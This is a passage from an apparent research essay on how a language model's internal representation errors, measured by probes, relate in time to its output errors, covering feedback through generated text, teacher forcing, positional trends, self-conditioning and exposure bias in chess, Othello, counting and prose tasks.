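$$\mathrm{Cov}(q_t,\, s_{t+k}) = c\,\varphi^k V + b\,\varphi^{k-1}\,\mathrm{var}\,r$$

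The sampling noise is gone, but $r$ remains. The curve is symmetric only if the probe captures everything that drives the output, which makes $\mathrm{var}\,r$ zero. Suppose we keep the total noise at 1 but make half of it $r$ and half of it $e$. The correlations for $y$ don't change, so we can't use them to detect $r$. For $q$, the correlation is 0.63 with the state one token ahead and 0.73 with the output one token ahead.

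At least some models probably have a large $r$. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a probe recovered the right answer on error trials from the final layer, where very little computation remains before the output.

Chess allows a more direct test. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess transcripts and gave each a probe that decodes the board from the final layer. They had the models play black against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to mislead the probe. For each illegal move a model made, they checked whether it would have been legal on the board the probe decoded, as it should be if a wrong board explains the error.

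The illegal moves were usually illegal on the decoded board too. For the model trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, only 14% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. The figure was 19% for the model trained on 16 million human games, and 2% when the same kind of model also learned to predict the board during training. It was higher for models trained on little data, between 26% and 58%. All the models in this test used greedy decoding, so unlucky sampling can't explain the moves that were also illegal on the decoded board. In the linear model, most of the illegal moves belong to $r$, at least for the models with plenty of training data.

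Balogh and Jelasity also compared the direction in which a small change to the hidden state most affects the probe with the direction in which it most affects the next-token prediction. The two were almost perpendicular in every model, as we would expect of unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space. This fits their conclusion that the decoded board has little influence on the moves. Using $q$ with a probe like this would remove the sampling noise but leave much of the bias.

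Greedy decoding also sets $e$ to zero, but it changes the text along with the noise. In another of their tests, the opponent played the model's own most likely move, provided it was legal. Under greedy decoding, the model trained on human games moved illegally or declared the game over too early in 29% of games. When it sampled from its four most likely tokens, the figure rose to 62%. Sampling noise accounts for a large share of that model's failures, so switching to greedy decoding leaves a researcher with fewer failures to study, and perhaps failures of a different kind.

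### Apparent persistence

Feedback also makes state errors seem to last longer than they would by themselves. In the worked example, an error without feedback keeps 60% of its size from one position to the next and halves in 1.4 tokens. In free-running text it keeps 80%, since $\varphi = a + bc$, and halves in 3.1 tokens. A researcher who measured the 0.8 could easily attribute all of it to the model's internal memory, when a quarter of it comes from feedback through the text.

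Longer persistence makes the correlations themselves less certain. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) points out that two series with positive autocorrelation hold fewer independent observations than they seem to. The usual first-order approximation for the variance of a correlation between two unrelated series of length $N$ is

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\rho) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \rho_s(k)\,\rho_y(k)$$

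where $\rho_s$ and $\rho_y$ are the autocorrelations of the two series. With the numbers above, 1,000 tokens of free-running text are worth about 325 independent ones. Without feedback they would be worth about 760. A test that treats every token as independent will therefore find too many significant leads in both cases, but the problem is worse in free-running text.

### Finding the true state of a text the model wrote

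So far I have assumed that we know the size of the representation error at every position. Measuring that error requires a true state to compare with the probe's prediction, and in free-running text the true state depends on what the model writes.

Suppose a researcher starts the coin game from a recorded story and lets the model continue it. In the recording, the coin next moves to box 1, but the model writes a legal move to box 3, so the coin is now in box 3. If the researcher keeps the labels from the recording, a probe that correctly decodes box 3 will count as wrong, and an apparent representation error will begin just when the text departs from the recording.

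*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows how large this artifact can be. The models read sequences of several types of brackets, in which the most recent unclosed bracket determines which type may close next. The experimenters changed brackets in the input and probed for the most recent unclosed one. At the point of the change, the probe's answer was correct for the altered sequence 100% of the time and for the original 0% of the time. The hidden state followed the text the model had received, and only labels recomputed from that text would show this.

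In board games, a program can do the recomputing. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sampled 1,000 games from Othello-GPT and determined the board at each point by running the model's own moves through a game engine. They then replayed the games through the model, which they, like Anderson, call teacher forcing. The engine also has to determine whose turn it is, because an Othello player with no legal move must pass and the transcripts don't mark passes, so counting moves can give the wrong answer.

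#### After an illegal move

An engine can track the state of the game through any sequence of legal moves, but the rules don't define the state after an illegal one. In the earlier coin example, the coin was in box 2 when the model began a move from box 3. Suppose the model then writes that the coin moved from box 3 to box 1, and the probe decodes box 1. If we rule that the impossible move did nothing, the coin is still in box 2 and the probe is wrong at every position that follows, but if we rule that the coin is now where the text put it, the probe is right.

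Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by using only positions where the game is still legal, but this has two drawbacks for a lead-lag analysis. First, the sample changes with position. Of their 1,000 games, only the 891 in which the model had made no illegal move remained by the end. If some games are harder for the model than others, the late positions come disproportionately from the easier ones.

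The second drawback is that there are no states left to examine after an illegal move. The researcher can find representation errors only before it, so the data can support "state first" or show no lead, but can't support "output first". Without later states, there is no feedback bias, but also no evidence that would reveal feedback. This limit applies only when illegal moves are the output measure. Probability errors are defined at every legal position, so they can still appear before or after a state error.

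Other programs continue the game after an illegal move. In one of Balogh and Jelasity's tests, described above, the model in effect plays both sides, but the program replaces any illegal move by white with a legal one. White's text is therefore free-running except at illegal moves, where feedback would matter most and the program supplies reference text instead. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), which tests chat models on games including chess, allows repeated attempts and counts a game as lost only after ten illegal moves in a row within one turn. If such a program leaves failed attempts in the prompt, they can still affect the model's later states. If it deletes them, the saved text looks like a legal game, with no record of the errors. So the number of illegal moves in a published transcript is hard to interpret without knowing how the program handled them.

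#### In the middle of a move

The true state can also be unclear in a text where every move is legal. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that the board has no clear true state partway through a written chess move, such as after the "f" in "Nf3". It therefore reads the board only at periods, which come just before white's moves in its notation. Balogh and Jelasity read the board at the last token of each move.

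Both choices are sensible, but they limit what a lead-lag analysis can find. The state is read only once at each of white's turns, so the smallest lead that can appear spans one move by each player. An analysis of these readings would miss the linear model's single-token leads and lags.

### Error rates that change with position

The other difficulty is that error rates may change over the course of a text for reasons unrelated to earlier errors. If the probe and the model's moves both get worse as a game goes on, their errors will tend to occur in the same part of the game, so they will correlate even if neither affects the other.

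To put this in symbols, let $m_s(t)$ and $m_y(t)$ be the average state and output errors at position $t$ across many games. When a researcher pools all positions, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,\, y_{t+k}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(s_t,\, y_{t+k} \mid t)\big]}_{\text{within positions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(m_s(t),\, m_y(t+k)\big)}_{\text{shared trend}}$$

If the errors are independent at every position, the first term is zero, but the second can still be large. Two steadily rising trends raise the correlation by about the same amount at all short lags, so they produce a plateau rather than a peak. The average aligned on onset is easier to misread. Suppose the probe's error rate rises steadily from 0 to 20% over a game, and the rate of illegal moves independently rises from 0 to 10%. The probe is wrong at 10% of positions overall, but at 13% of the positions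 where illegal moves occur, because illegal moves come mostly from late in the game. It is also wrong about 13% of the time a few moves earlier. Compared with the 10% average, this looks like a rise in internal errors just before the output error.

#### Illegal moves by move number

Cao and colleagues plot Othello-GPT's probability of making an illegal move against the move number. According to the appendix, the curve is cumulative, giving the probability of an illegal move at any point so far. It reaches 7.1% at move 58, which would be only about 0.13% per move if spread evenly over the game. A cumulative probability will almost inevitably rise, although this curve isn't perfectly smooth because games leave the average when they become illegal. The rise therefore doesn't show whether the risk at a single move goes up.

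By move 59, 11.5% of the sampled games contained an illegal move, which is also more than the curve suggests. The games that dropped out probably account for part of the gap, because they are likely the ones where the model gave illegal moves the most probability.

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues measured the risk at each length separately. They gave models random legal games cut off after different numbers of moves, and checked whether each model's next move was legal. For a chess model, accuracy fell steadily between 10 and 40 moves. For a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, accuracy averaged 95% but was lowest in the middle of the game. It was 88% after 15 moves and stayed below average from about move 10 to move 30. They point out that the number of legal moves in Othello also grows and then shrinks over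 a game, and that the model may have memorized common openings.

A trend that rises and falls can create a false lead at a specific lag. If a probe were least accurate around move 20 and the model played worst around move 15, the cross-correlation would tend to peak with output errors leading probe errors by five moves, even if neither influenced the other.

The models in this test didn't write the games, so their earlier output errors can't have caused the trend. The chess model got worse as the games got longer, even though every move it had read was legal. So when free-running games show more errors later, we can't assume that earlier errors caused them.

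The direction of the trend also depends on the task and the model. *ChessArena* (2025) had general-purpose language models play chess. Their illegal moves became rarer as pieces left the board, falling from 5.5% of moves with at least 24 pieces to 1.6% with 12 or fewer, and were most common when the player had more than 30 legal moves. In contrast, the chess model that Rohekar and colleagues tested made illegal moves more often as a game went on.

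The amount of text a study needs also depends on how often illegal moves occur. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced Othello-GPT, tested the model's top choice at each point in held-out games. The version trained on random games picked an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the one trained on championship games did so 5.17% of the time. At 0.01%, 1,000 games of 60 moves would contain about six errors, far too few to distinguish a lead from a trend.

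#### Probe accuracy by move number

Probe accuracy also changes over the course of a game, and the trend depends on how we score the probes. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes got steadily worse at identifying pieces later in a game, while their accuracy over all 64 squares stayed high because the board empties. A probe that answered "empty" for every square would be right half the time at the start of a game, when there are 32 pieces, and 84% of the time when there are 10.

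To correct for this, they also computed a piece accuracy, which leaves out empty squares that the probe correctly classifies as empty. For the model trained on 500,000 random games with next-token prediction, accuracy was 84% over all squares, but piece accuracy was only 60%. A researcher who scored the whole board might conclude that representation errors barely change over a game, even though piece accuracy would show them rising. If illegal moves also become more common, as they did in the chess model of Rohekar and colleagues, that researcher would miss a correlation that piece accuracy would show from the same hidden states.

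The bracket models' next-token accuracy rose from 25% early in the sequence to 77% near the end, as the remaining brackets became easier to predict. The accuracy of the probe for the most recent unclosed bracket was nearly perfect for most of the sequence and fell to 97.1% at the end. Output errors became rarer while representation errors became slightly more common. Pooling the positions would push the correlation between the two kinds of error below zero, which could hide a real tendency for wrong states to produce wrong outputs.

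Length can also cause a sudden failure. Balogh and Jelasity trained their models on games of at most 150 moves, and many of the models became extremely unreliable once a game passed that point. This was most common in models trained on a large set of games to predict all the legal moves at once. If the probe fails at about the same move, the two errors will begin almost together in every long game, and which error seems to come first may depend only on which is more sensitive to length. Cao and colleagues call the move number the "strongest nuisance variable" in their data, and they drew equal numbers of examples from each move number to keep it from driving their results.

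## How much a model's own errors change what follows

To measure the feedback alone (the coefficient $b$ in the linear model), a researcher has to choose the errors in a text instead of waiting for the model to make them.

### Errors planted in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on running sums. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word and had to answer with the total so far. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

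The accuracy of single turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with no errors in the history, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as they raised the error rate, an effect they call self-conditioning.

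The study counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise one early mistake would make every later answer wrong, and the result would be trivial.

The planted answers count as reference text, although they are false. The model's hidden states did not produce them, so any difference in later accuracy must come from the tokens. But the experiment measures the effect of a whole history of errors, which may be much larger than the effect of a single error sampled by chance.

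Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no less affected by errors in the history. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the error rate in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability as learning from examples in the prompt, so a model that is good at continuing patterns will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

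The effect of earlier errors disappeared when the Qwen3 models used thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue the text. It may also be because the program deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they reasoned from scratch each time. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. If they instead recomputed the total from all the words, the scoring must have differed from the stated rule, which would mark a true total as wrong if it followed a false one.

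Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step was not enough by itself to stop them from making more mistakes after a history with errors. The test is imperfect, though, because Sinha and colleagues had to write the flawed reasoning for that history with a program.

Gemma3-12B also kept going for longer when its context window held only the most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. This is possible because the task requires only the last total and the new word. But the window both removes old errors and shortens the text, so this test can't show which of the two made the difference.

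Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks for agents (models that act through tools) and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent might also repeat a mistake because its original cause persisted.

### Carrying a wrong value forward

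After an error enters its history, a model can make new errors or only carry the old one forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) distinguishes these cases by scoring several parts of one task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off and greedy decoding, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before. Its own answers stayed in the history.

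In 20 runs, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, but failures to recognize duplicates became more common. Among runs that had not yet made such an error, the rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Serval then looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, and the rate still rose, from about 0.1% to 1.3%. The 1.3% rests on just five errors, but a repetition on another machine gave nearly the same result. So some of the rise occurs without earlier errors in the history. Similarly, the chess model got worse over legal games it had not written.

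Serval next added 10 to the count in a single answer at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. With the correct count stated before every message, the model returned to it in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

The later counts would all be correct under the rule Sinha and colleagues use, because each adds one to the last, but they would all differ from the true count. If a probe for the count tracked the written value, it would show one planted output error followed by a long run of representation errors, even though the model added one correctly at every later step.

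The count can also fail when the text contains no errors. It failed in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant but error-free text came before each message. In a later test of 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs with the block alone, in 19 when Serval added neutral text, and in none when Serval instead added an exact reminder of the count. The reminder was as long as the neutral text, so length alone doesn't explain why it prevented the failures. These results come from one small model and a count that only goes up by one.

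### The written record and the state of the environment

An agent's mistake can affect its later steps through the environment as well as through the text. If it books the wrong venue, the booking remains even after someone edits the conversation to show the right one. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, varied the two separately by pausing agents mid-task, changing either the written history or the environment, and letting a model continue from there.

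In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday applications, the researchers froze the agent just after it had written to a database. They then chose whether the database contained the change and whether the message in the history reported success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks completed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 combined.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present |
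|---|---|---|
| Failure | 45% | 38% |
| Success | 28% | 49% |

A false message made results worse in both columns, and the same report of success helped or hurt depending on the database. In a second benchmark, the agent had entered a wrong value. The next model got 66% of the remaining targets right when a note pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was neutral. Rewriting the history to show the agent entering the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place.

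In the coin game, for example, a false statement about the coin changes only the record, but a move changes both the record and the coin's true location. When an agent takes a wrong action, repairing the text therefore removes only part of the action's effect, and a lead-lag analysis would need to track the environment's true state separately from the text.

Most of the histories here came from a different model than the one that continued them. Only GPT-5.5 in AppWorld continued its own. The experiments therefore show how models respond to errors in their context, but provide less evidence about whether it matters which model made those errors.

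### First and later tokens of a false passage

A model's error can also affect later tokens in the same sentence. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) uses RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked each false or unsupported passage. Snel and Oh recomputed the output scores for responses from three Llama-2 chat models and one Mistral model, each with 1,395 to 1,953 marked passages, and tested whether simple measures of uncertainty could distinguish the marked tokens from the rest.

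Entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability) gave an AUROC close to 0.8 on the first token of a passage, but every measure was only slightly above chance (0.5) on later tokens in the same passage. Presumably the model spreads its probability widely when it starts a false claim, but concentrates it on tokens that continue the claim once the start is in its context.

Part of the difference may arise because the first token of a phrase, such as a name, is usually harder to predict than the rest, whether or not the phrase is correct. Snel and Oh compared the false passages with correct text, but they grouped the correct tokens by position in the response rather than within a phrase, so they can't rule this out. The annotators also marked whole passages, which will include many tokens that are not wrong in themselves.

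Either way, the later tokens dominate any analysis that pools all erroneous tokens. Half the passages were longer than six to eight tokens, depending on the model. When all the groups share the same correct tokens for comparison, the pooled AUROC is simply their weighted average. For a passage of seven tokens, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the first and, say, 0.52 for the other six, that is

$$\frac{0.80 + 6 \times 0.52}{7} = 0.56$$

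A researcher who saw only the 0.56 would conclude that the output gives hardly any sign of an error, although it gives a fairly good one when the error begins. Hidden states would then look more informative relative to the output than they are.

Pooling can also reverse the apparent order. Suppose an unlucky draw at position 41 starts a false passage that runs to position 47, and that first token makes the hidden state go wrong at position 42. The output errors at positions 44 to 47 come at least two tokens after the state goes wrong. Four of the seven output errors therefore seem to show that the state went wrong first, when the output did. Counting only the first output error avoids this.

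Snel and Oh used output scores throughout. They expect hidden states to show an even larger difference between first and later tokens, but they didn't test this.

### Exposure bias and self-recovery

Researchers were debating feedback before these experiments. Since the mid-2010s, they have used the term "exposure bias" for the mismatch between training a model on real text and having it continue its own. They worry that an early mistake leads the model into unfamiliar text, where it makes more mistakes. *Professor Forcing* was one of many attempts to eliminate this mismatch through training.

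He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, found that exposure bias did little damage and that the damage did not seem to grow. An earlier version, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), describes the experiments in detail. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles, gave it a prefix of either real text or its own output, and let it continue. If exposure bias mattered, the continuations should have been better after real text, and the advantage should have grown with the length of the prefix.

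He and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores how much the wording of a text overlaps with real text, and divided the score after real prefixes by the score after the model's own. For prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. When they shuffled the words of the prefix, the ratio was 1.059 at 20 tokens and 1.102 at 60. So the measure can detect damage, and when the prefix is bad enough, the damage grows with its length. But even after a shuffled prefix, the model soon returned to fairly normal prose, which they call self-recovery.

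He and colleagues measured recovery of style. They acknowledge that their score ignores whether a continuation is consistent with its prefix. For example, after a shuffled article about an air force officer, their model wrote a fluent sentence about another man replacing him in October 1942. A model that put the coin in the wrong box and told the rest of the story in good English would count as recovered.

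#### Excess accumulated error

The case for compounding comes from Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treat text generation as imitation of an expert and borrow a measure from that field. At each position they compute how far the model's distribution $p$ is from the expert's distribution $o$, as the KL divergence

$$d_t = \sum_w o(w \mid \text{prefix}) \log \frac{o(w \mid \text{prefix})}{p(w \mid \text{prefix})}$$

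Let $\epsilon_{\le l}$ be the average of $d_t$ over the first $l$ positions when the expert wrote the prefixes, and $R_{\le l}$ the expected sum of $d_t$ over the same positions when the model did. The excess accumulated error is

$$\%\mathrm{ExAccErr}(l) = 100 \times \frac{R_{\le l} - l\,\epsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\epsilon_{\le l}}$$

If the divergence adds up to 10 nats over 100 tokens of the expert's text and 14 nats over 100 tokens of the model's own, the excess is 4 nats, or 40%. Subtracting the divergence on the expert's text removes the errors that the model makes on good text, including any rise with position, and leaves the effect of who wrote the prefix. Wrong tokens are only part of that effect, since the model's own text also differs in other ways, such as its lower entropy.

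Arora and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 model, with another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, as the expert. They took 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let the model write until the text reached up to 512 tokens. The excess was 39% with plain sampling, 61% with greedy decoding and 70% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one. (The caption of one of their graphs puts the figure for greedy decoding at over 70%.)

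The accumulated error grows almost quadratically with length, but the amount is modest. In the worst case the theory allows, the total at length $l$ would be $l$ times the error without accumulation, or about 500 times here. The measured total was between 1.4 and 1.7 times that error.

#### Comparing the two results

Much of the disagreement may come from the length of the text. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, the excess grew roughly linearly with length. If it reached 39% at around 500 tokens, it would have been about 5% at 60 tokens, the length of He and colleagues' longest prefixes in the BLEU test. He and colleagues also compared next-word distributions directly, and they report an excess of about 1% or 2% for the model's own prefixes (ratios of about 1.01 or 1.02).

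The choice of expert probably matters too. Arora and colleagues compare a general model with one specialized in Wikipedia. Once the text stops resembling Wikipedia, the two models may disagree for reasons that have little to do with mistakes, and neither reliably predicts what a person would write next. In their test of next-word distributions, He and colleagues avoided this problem by treating an existing model as the true source of the text.

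The evidence that errors compound is strongest for tasks that carry a value from one answer to the next, in models that answer without thinking first. Sinha and colleagues show this most directly by planting errors. There is also good evidence of compounding in older models under greedy decoding, where the main symptom is repetition. Other evidence suggests that models recover from their own errors over short distances in sampled, open-ended prose, when recovery is judged by fluency rather than factual accuracy. The thinking models also resisted planted errors on the running-sum task, which measured accuracy.

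In a lead-lag study of the coin game, a model could ignore a false statement and work out the location again, because the moves are still in the text. It could also copy the last stated location, as Qwen3-8B copied its count. Which it does will largely determine the strength of the feedback, and may well differ between models given the same text.

### From later outputs to the probed state

Nearly all of these experiments measure how tokens affect later outputs. In a standard transformer, a token can change a later output only by changing the hidden states in between, so self-conditioning proves that something in those states changed. But the change need not be in the world state that a probe decodes. Like the careless narrator in the coin game, the model might still encode the correct total while it writes false ones. The strength of self-conditioning is therefore only indirect evidence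 about $b$.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, used hidden states to study repetitive loops, in which GPT-2 writes the same words over and over. These loops occurred in about 93% of texts generated with greedy decoding and in fewer than 1% of those generated with sampling. For each state in a generated text, they counted how many states from real text, at the same layer and nearly the same position, lay within a fixed distance. A low count means that real text rarely produces a similar state.

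The count fell quickly as the text went on with greedy decoding, but only slightly with sampling. It dropped below the count for real text about ten tokens before the first repetition began. The text was already going wrong by then, so the drop is not clear evidence that an internal failure preceded a visible one. Chiang and Chen compared pairs of passages without knowing which was real, using only the part before the looping sentence first appeared, and picked out the generated one in 78% of 50 pairs. A hidden state depends only on the prefix, so unusual states may simply reflect unusual text.

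The measure is also hard to interpret near the loop itself. The count rose sharply just before the repetition when the comparison text came from GPT-2's training data, but kept falling when the comparison text was unseen. Chiang and Chen suggest that the model was processing its own odd text as if it had memorized it. Even without this problem, the result couldn't show whether a probe for some fact would have gone wrong, because distance from real text isn't a world state.

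They had more direct evidence that tokens alone can start a loop. They placed the first sentence of a real article after an unrelated passage and measured how closely GPT-2's continuation matched the sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.15 when the sentence appeared once and 0.49 when it appeared three times in a row. Because they had supplied the repetition themselves, no earlier failure in the model's states could have caused it.

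## How fixed reference text biases the estimate

Under teacher forcing, the reference text still affects the model's hidden states. Someone who knew where the coin was chose every reference token, so the tokens carry information about its location. The linear model ignores this effect. Its curve became symmetric when we set $b = 0$ to represent the removal of feedback that teacher forcing is meant to achieve.

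### Correct tokens repair the state

Suppose a story has eight moves, and the narrator states the coin's location after each of the first seven. After the eighth, the researcher asks where the coin is and counts only that answer as output. The model's internal state goes wrong at the third move. In free-running text, the model will probably write a false location, read it back and carry the error through to the answer, so the internal error precedes the output error by five moves. Under teacher forcing, the text gives the true location after the third move, the state recovers, and the answer is right. Only an error that begins during the eighth move can affect the answer, so the lead must be less than one move.

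In the linear model, repair lowers $a$, the share of a state error that carries over to the next position. If true statements reduce $a$ from 0.6 to 0.3, the curve stays symmetric but becomes much narrower. The same-row correlation falls only from 0.53 to 0.46, while the correlation when the state leads by one row falls from 0.32 to 0.14. That lead is lag 2 in the position convention, the shortest that a monitor could use. The researcher would conclude that hidden states give little warning, when the text had corrected most of the errors before they could provide a warning.

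A true statement corrects a weak error more fully than a firm one. In the earlier example, reading "2" raised the probability of box 2 from 35% to about 98%. If the state had given box 2 only 1%, the same statement would have raised it to about 50%, and a second true statement would have raised it to 99%. Teacher forcing therefore removes weak errors almost at once and leaves firm ones, so the remaining representation errors are not a typical sample.

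Repair also happens in free-running text, where every statement before the model's first false one is true. Given the same prefix, each of these statements has the same effect on the model's internal state no matter who wrote it. An average aligned on the first false statement should therefore differ less between teacher-forced and free-running text than a cross-correlation, which also includes everything after that statement.

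There is good evidence of repair in outputs. When Serval stated the right count before every message, Qwen3-8B returned to it, usually after one step. The evidence for hidden states is less direct. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) had Qwen3-14B and the weaker OLMo3-7B-Think describe the scenes in 1,024 image captions, then had each model read both sets of descriptions. They measured how closely the similarities between a model's hidden states matched the similarities between the images, as computed by a vision model. OLMo3's states matched the images better when it read Qwen3's descriptions than when it read its own.

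But when Qwen3 read OLMo3's descriptions, the match improved at first, then got worse as more tokens entered the average. Wang, Isola and Cheung suggest that the later tokens contradicted what Qwen3 had learned in training. In one description, OLMo3 placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station near Toronto. These results fit the idea that accurate text improves a model's states and inaccurate text makes them worse, but they concern whole descriptions, so they can't show how fast a single true token corrects a single wrong state.

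### Surprising tokens disturb the state

Reference text can also make a hidden state less accurate, even when every token is correct. Suppose the coin is in box 2 and has always gone to box 3 from there. After "The coin goes from box 2 to box", the model gives "3" a probability of 0.95 and "1" a probability of 0.05. Both moves are legal, and the writer chose "1". Its surprisal is 3.0 nats, so a researcher who measures output errors by surprisal records a large error. The hidden state must now encode a location to which the model gave a low probability, and the probe may still decode box 3 for a token or two. The researcher would then record a representation error after the output error, although the model's output contained no mistake and there was no feedback.

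We can add this to the linear model. Let $z_t$ be the surprisal of the next reference token, measured from its average, and let $w_t$ be the part that has nothing to do with the state error, such as the writer's free choices. Then

$$s_{t+1} = a\,s_t + g\,z_t + u_t, \qquad z_t = c\,s_t + w_t$$

where $g$ is the effect of a surprising token on the next state. These are the equations for free-running text, with $g$ in place of $b$ and $w$ in place of the output noise, so the covariances have the same form too. If $g = 0.4$ and $\mathrm{var}\,w = 1$, the correlations are exactly those in the feedback column of the earlier table, with 0.70 when the surprisal is ahead by one token and 0.53 when the state is. From this curve alone, a researcher can't tell whether the model misled itself or the writer surprised it.

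$g$ can be positive or negative. The true "2" at position 41 in the original example was also somewhat surprising, at 1.05 nats, but it corrected the state. A surprising token tends to lower the state error when it corrects an existing mistake in the state, and may raise it when it introduces new information. Most reference text contains both kinds of token, and $g$ is their net effect.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested what a single surprising token does to the next prediction. They kept the context fixed, appended one token from one of 20 ranks in the model's own distribution, and measured how the entropy changed. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $H'$ the entropy after it and $S$ the token's surprisal, the results roughly followed a line:

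$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx \alpha\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

Tokens drawn from the distribution have an average surprisal of $H$, so the fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. More surprising tokens made the next distribution more uncertain. The slope $\alpha$ was similar for Llama-3.1-70B's chat version in a conversation, the same version on web text, and the base model on web text. (A base model is trained only to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant.) So the state changes after a surprising token even in a base model reading text written by people. The experiment didn't test whether a probe for a fact, such as the coin's location, would give a wrong reading as a result.

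Probability error mostly avoids the problem. It is zero in the example with the unexpected move, because "1" and "3" are both legal. It doesn't help where only one token is correct, because that token's surprisal is then $-\log(1-q)$, so surprisal and probability error rank positions in the same order. But the model did give probability to wrong tokens at those positions, so the researcher is at least measuring the effect of a real error.

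### The text decides when an error can show

A hidden state can be wrong for many tokens before the text next states a number. Suppose the reference text states the coin's location every $n$ tokens, and the state goes wrong at a random point between two statements and stays wrong until the next one. The lead is then equally likely to be any number of tokens from 1 to $n$, and averages $(n+1)/2$.

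Some errors will also fade before the text tests them. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a wrong state is still wrong one token later. An error that begins $k$ tokens before the number is still there when the model predicts it with probability $\lambda^{k-1}$. The share of errors that ever show in the output, and the average lead of those that do, are

$$\frac{1-\lambda^n}{n(1-\lambda)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1-\lambda} - \frac{n\lambda^n}{1-\lambda^n}$$

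| Location stated every | Errors that last: average lead | Errors that fade ($\lambda = 0.8$): average lead | Errors that fade: share that show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 5.5 tokens | 3.8 tokens | 45% |
| 30 tokens | 15.5 tokens | 5.0 tokens | 17% |

The model behaves identically in both rows. If its internal errors last, the lead looks almost three times as long when the writer mentions the location less often. If they fade, the lead changes little, but most of the errors never reach the output, and the researcher may count them as false alarms by the probe.

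In free-running text, the model's own output sets the schedule on which the fact is tested. A model that is unsure where the coin is might write about something else first, so the schedule could depend on the errors the researcher wants to time. Reference text has the advantage that its schedule can't depend on the model's errors. But lead times from two reference texts are comparable only if both test the fact equally often. Counting leads in statements that test the fact, rather than in tokens, would help, since an error that shows at the first such statement would then have the same lead however long the wait was.

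In board games, each move tests only part of the board. If the hidden state has a bishop on the wrong square, the error may not affect the output until that bishop, or a piece it blocks or attacks, becomes relevant. Probability error reduces this delay because it counts every illegal move the model might have made, including moves by the misplaced bishop.

A related problem with annotated prose is that the marked passage can begin before the text makes any false claim. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "born in 2002", where only the last two digits may be wrong. A researcher who takes the first marked token as the onset would place the output error several tokens too early. An internal error that arose just before those digits would then appear to follow the output error.

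### Text by another writer

These three biases depend on the content of the reference tokens. A model might also process text differently depending on who wrote it. This is consistent with the replay identity, because different writers produce different tokens, and those tokens may contain signs of authorship that affect the model's states.

#### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey had five chat models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, formatted as its own turn in a conversation, and the researchers averaged the entropy of its next-token distributions. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had written. If one model's answers had been more predictable, all five models should have had their lowest entropy on that same set.

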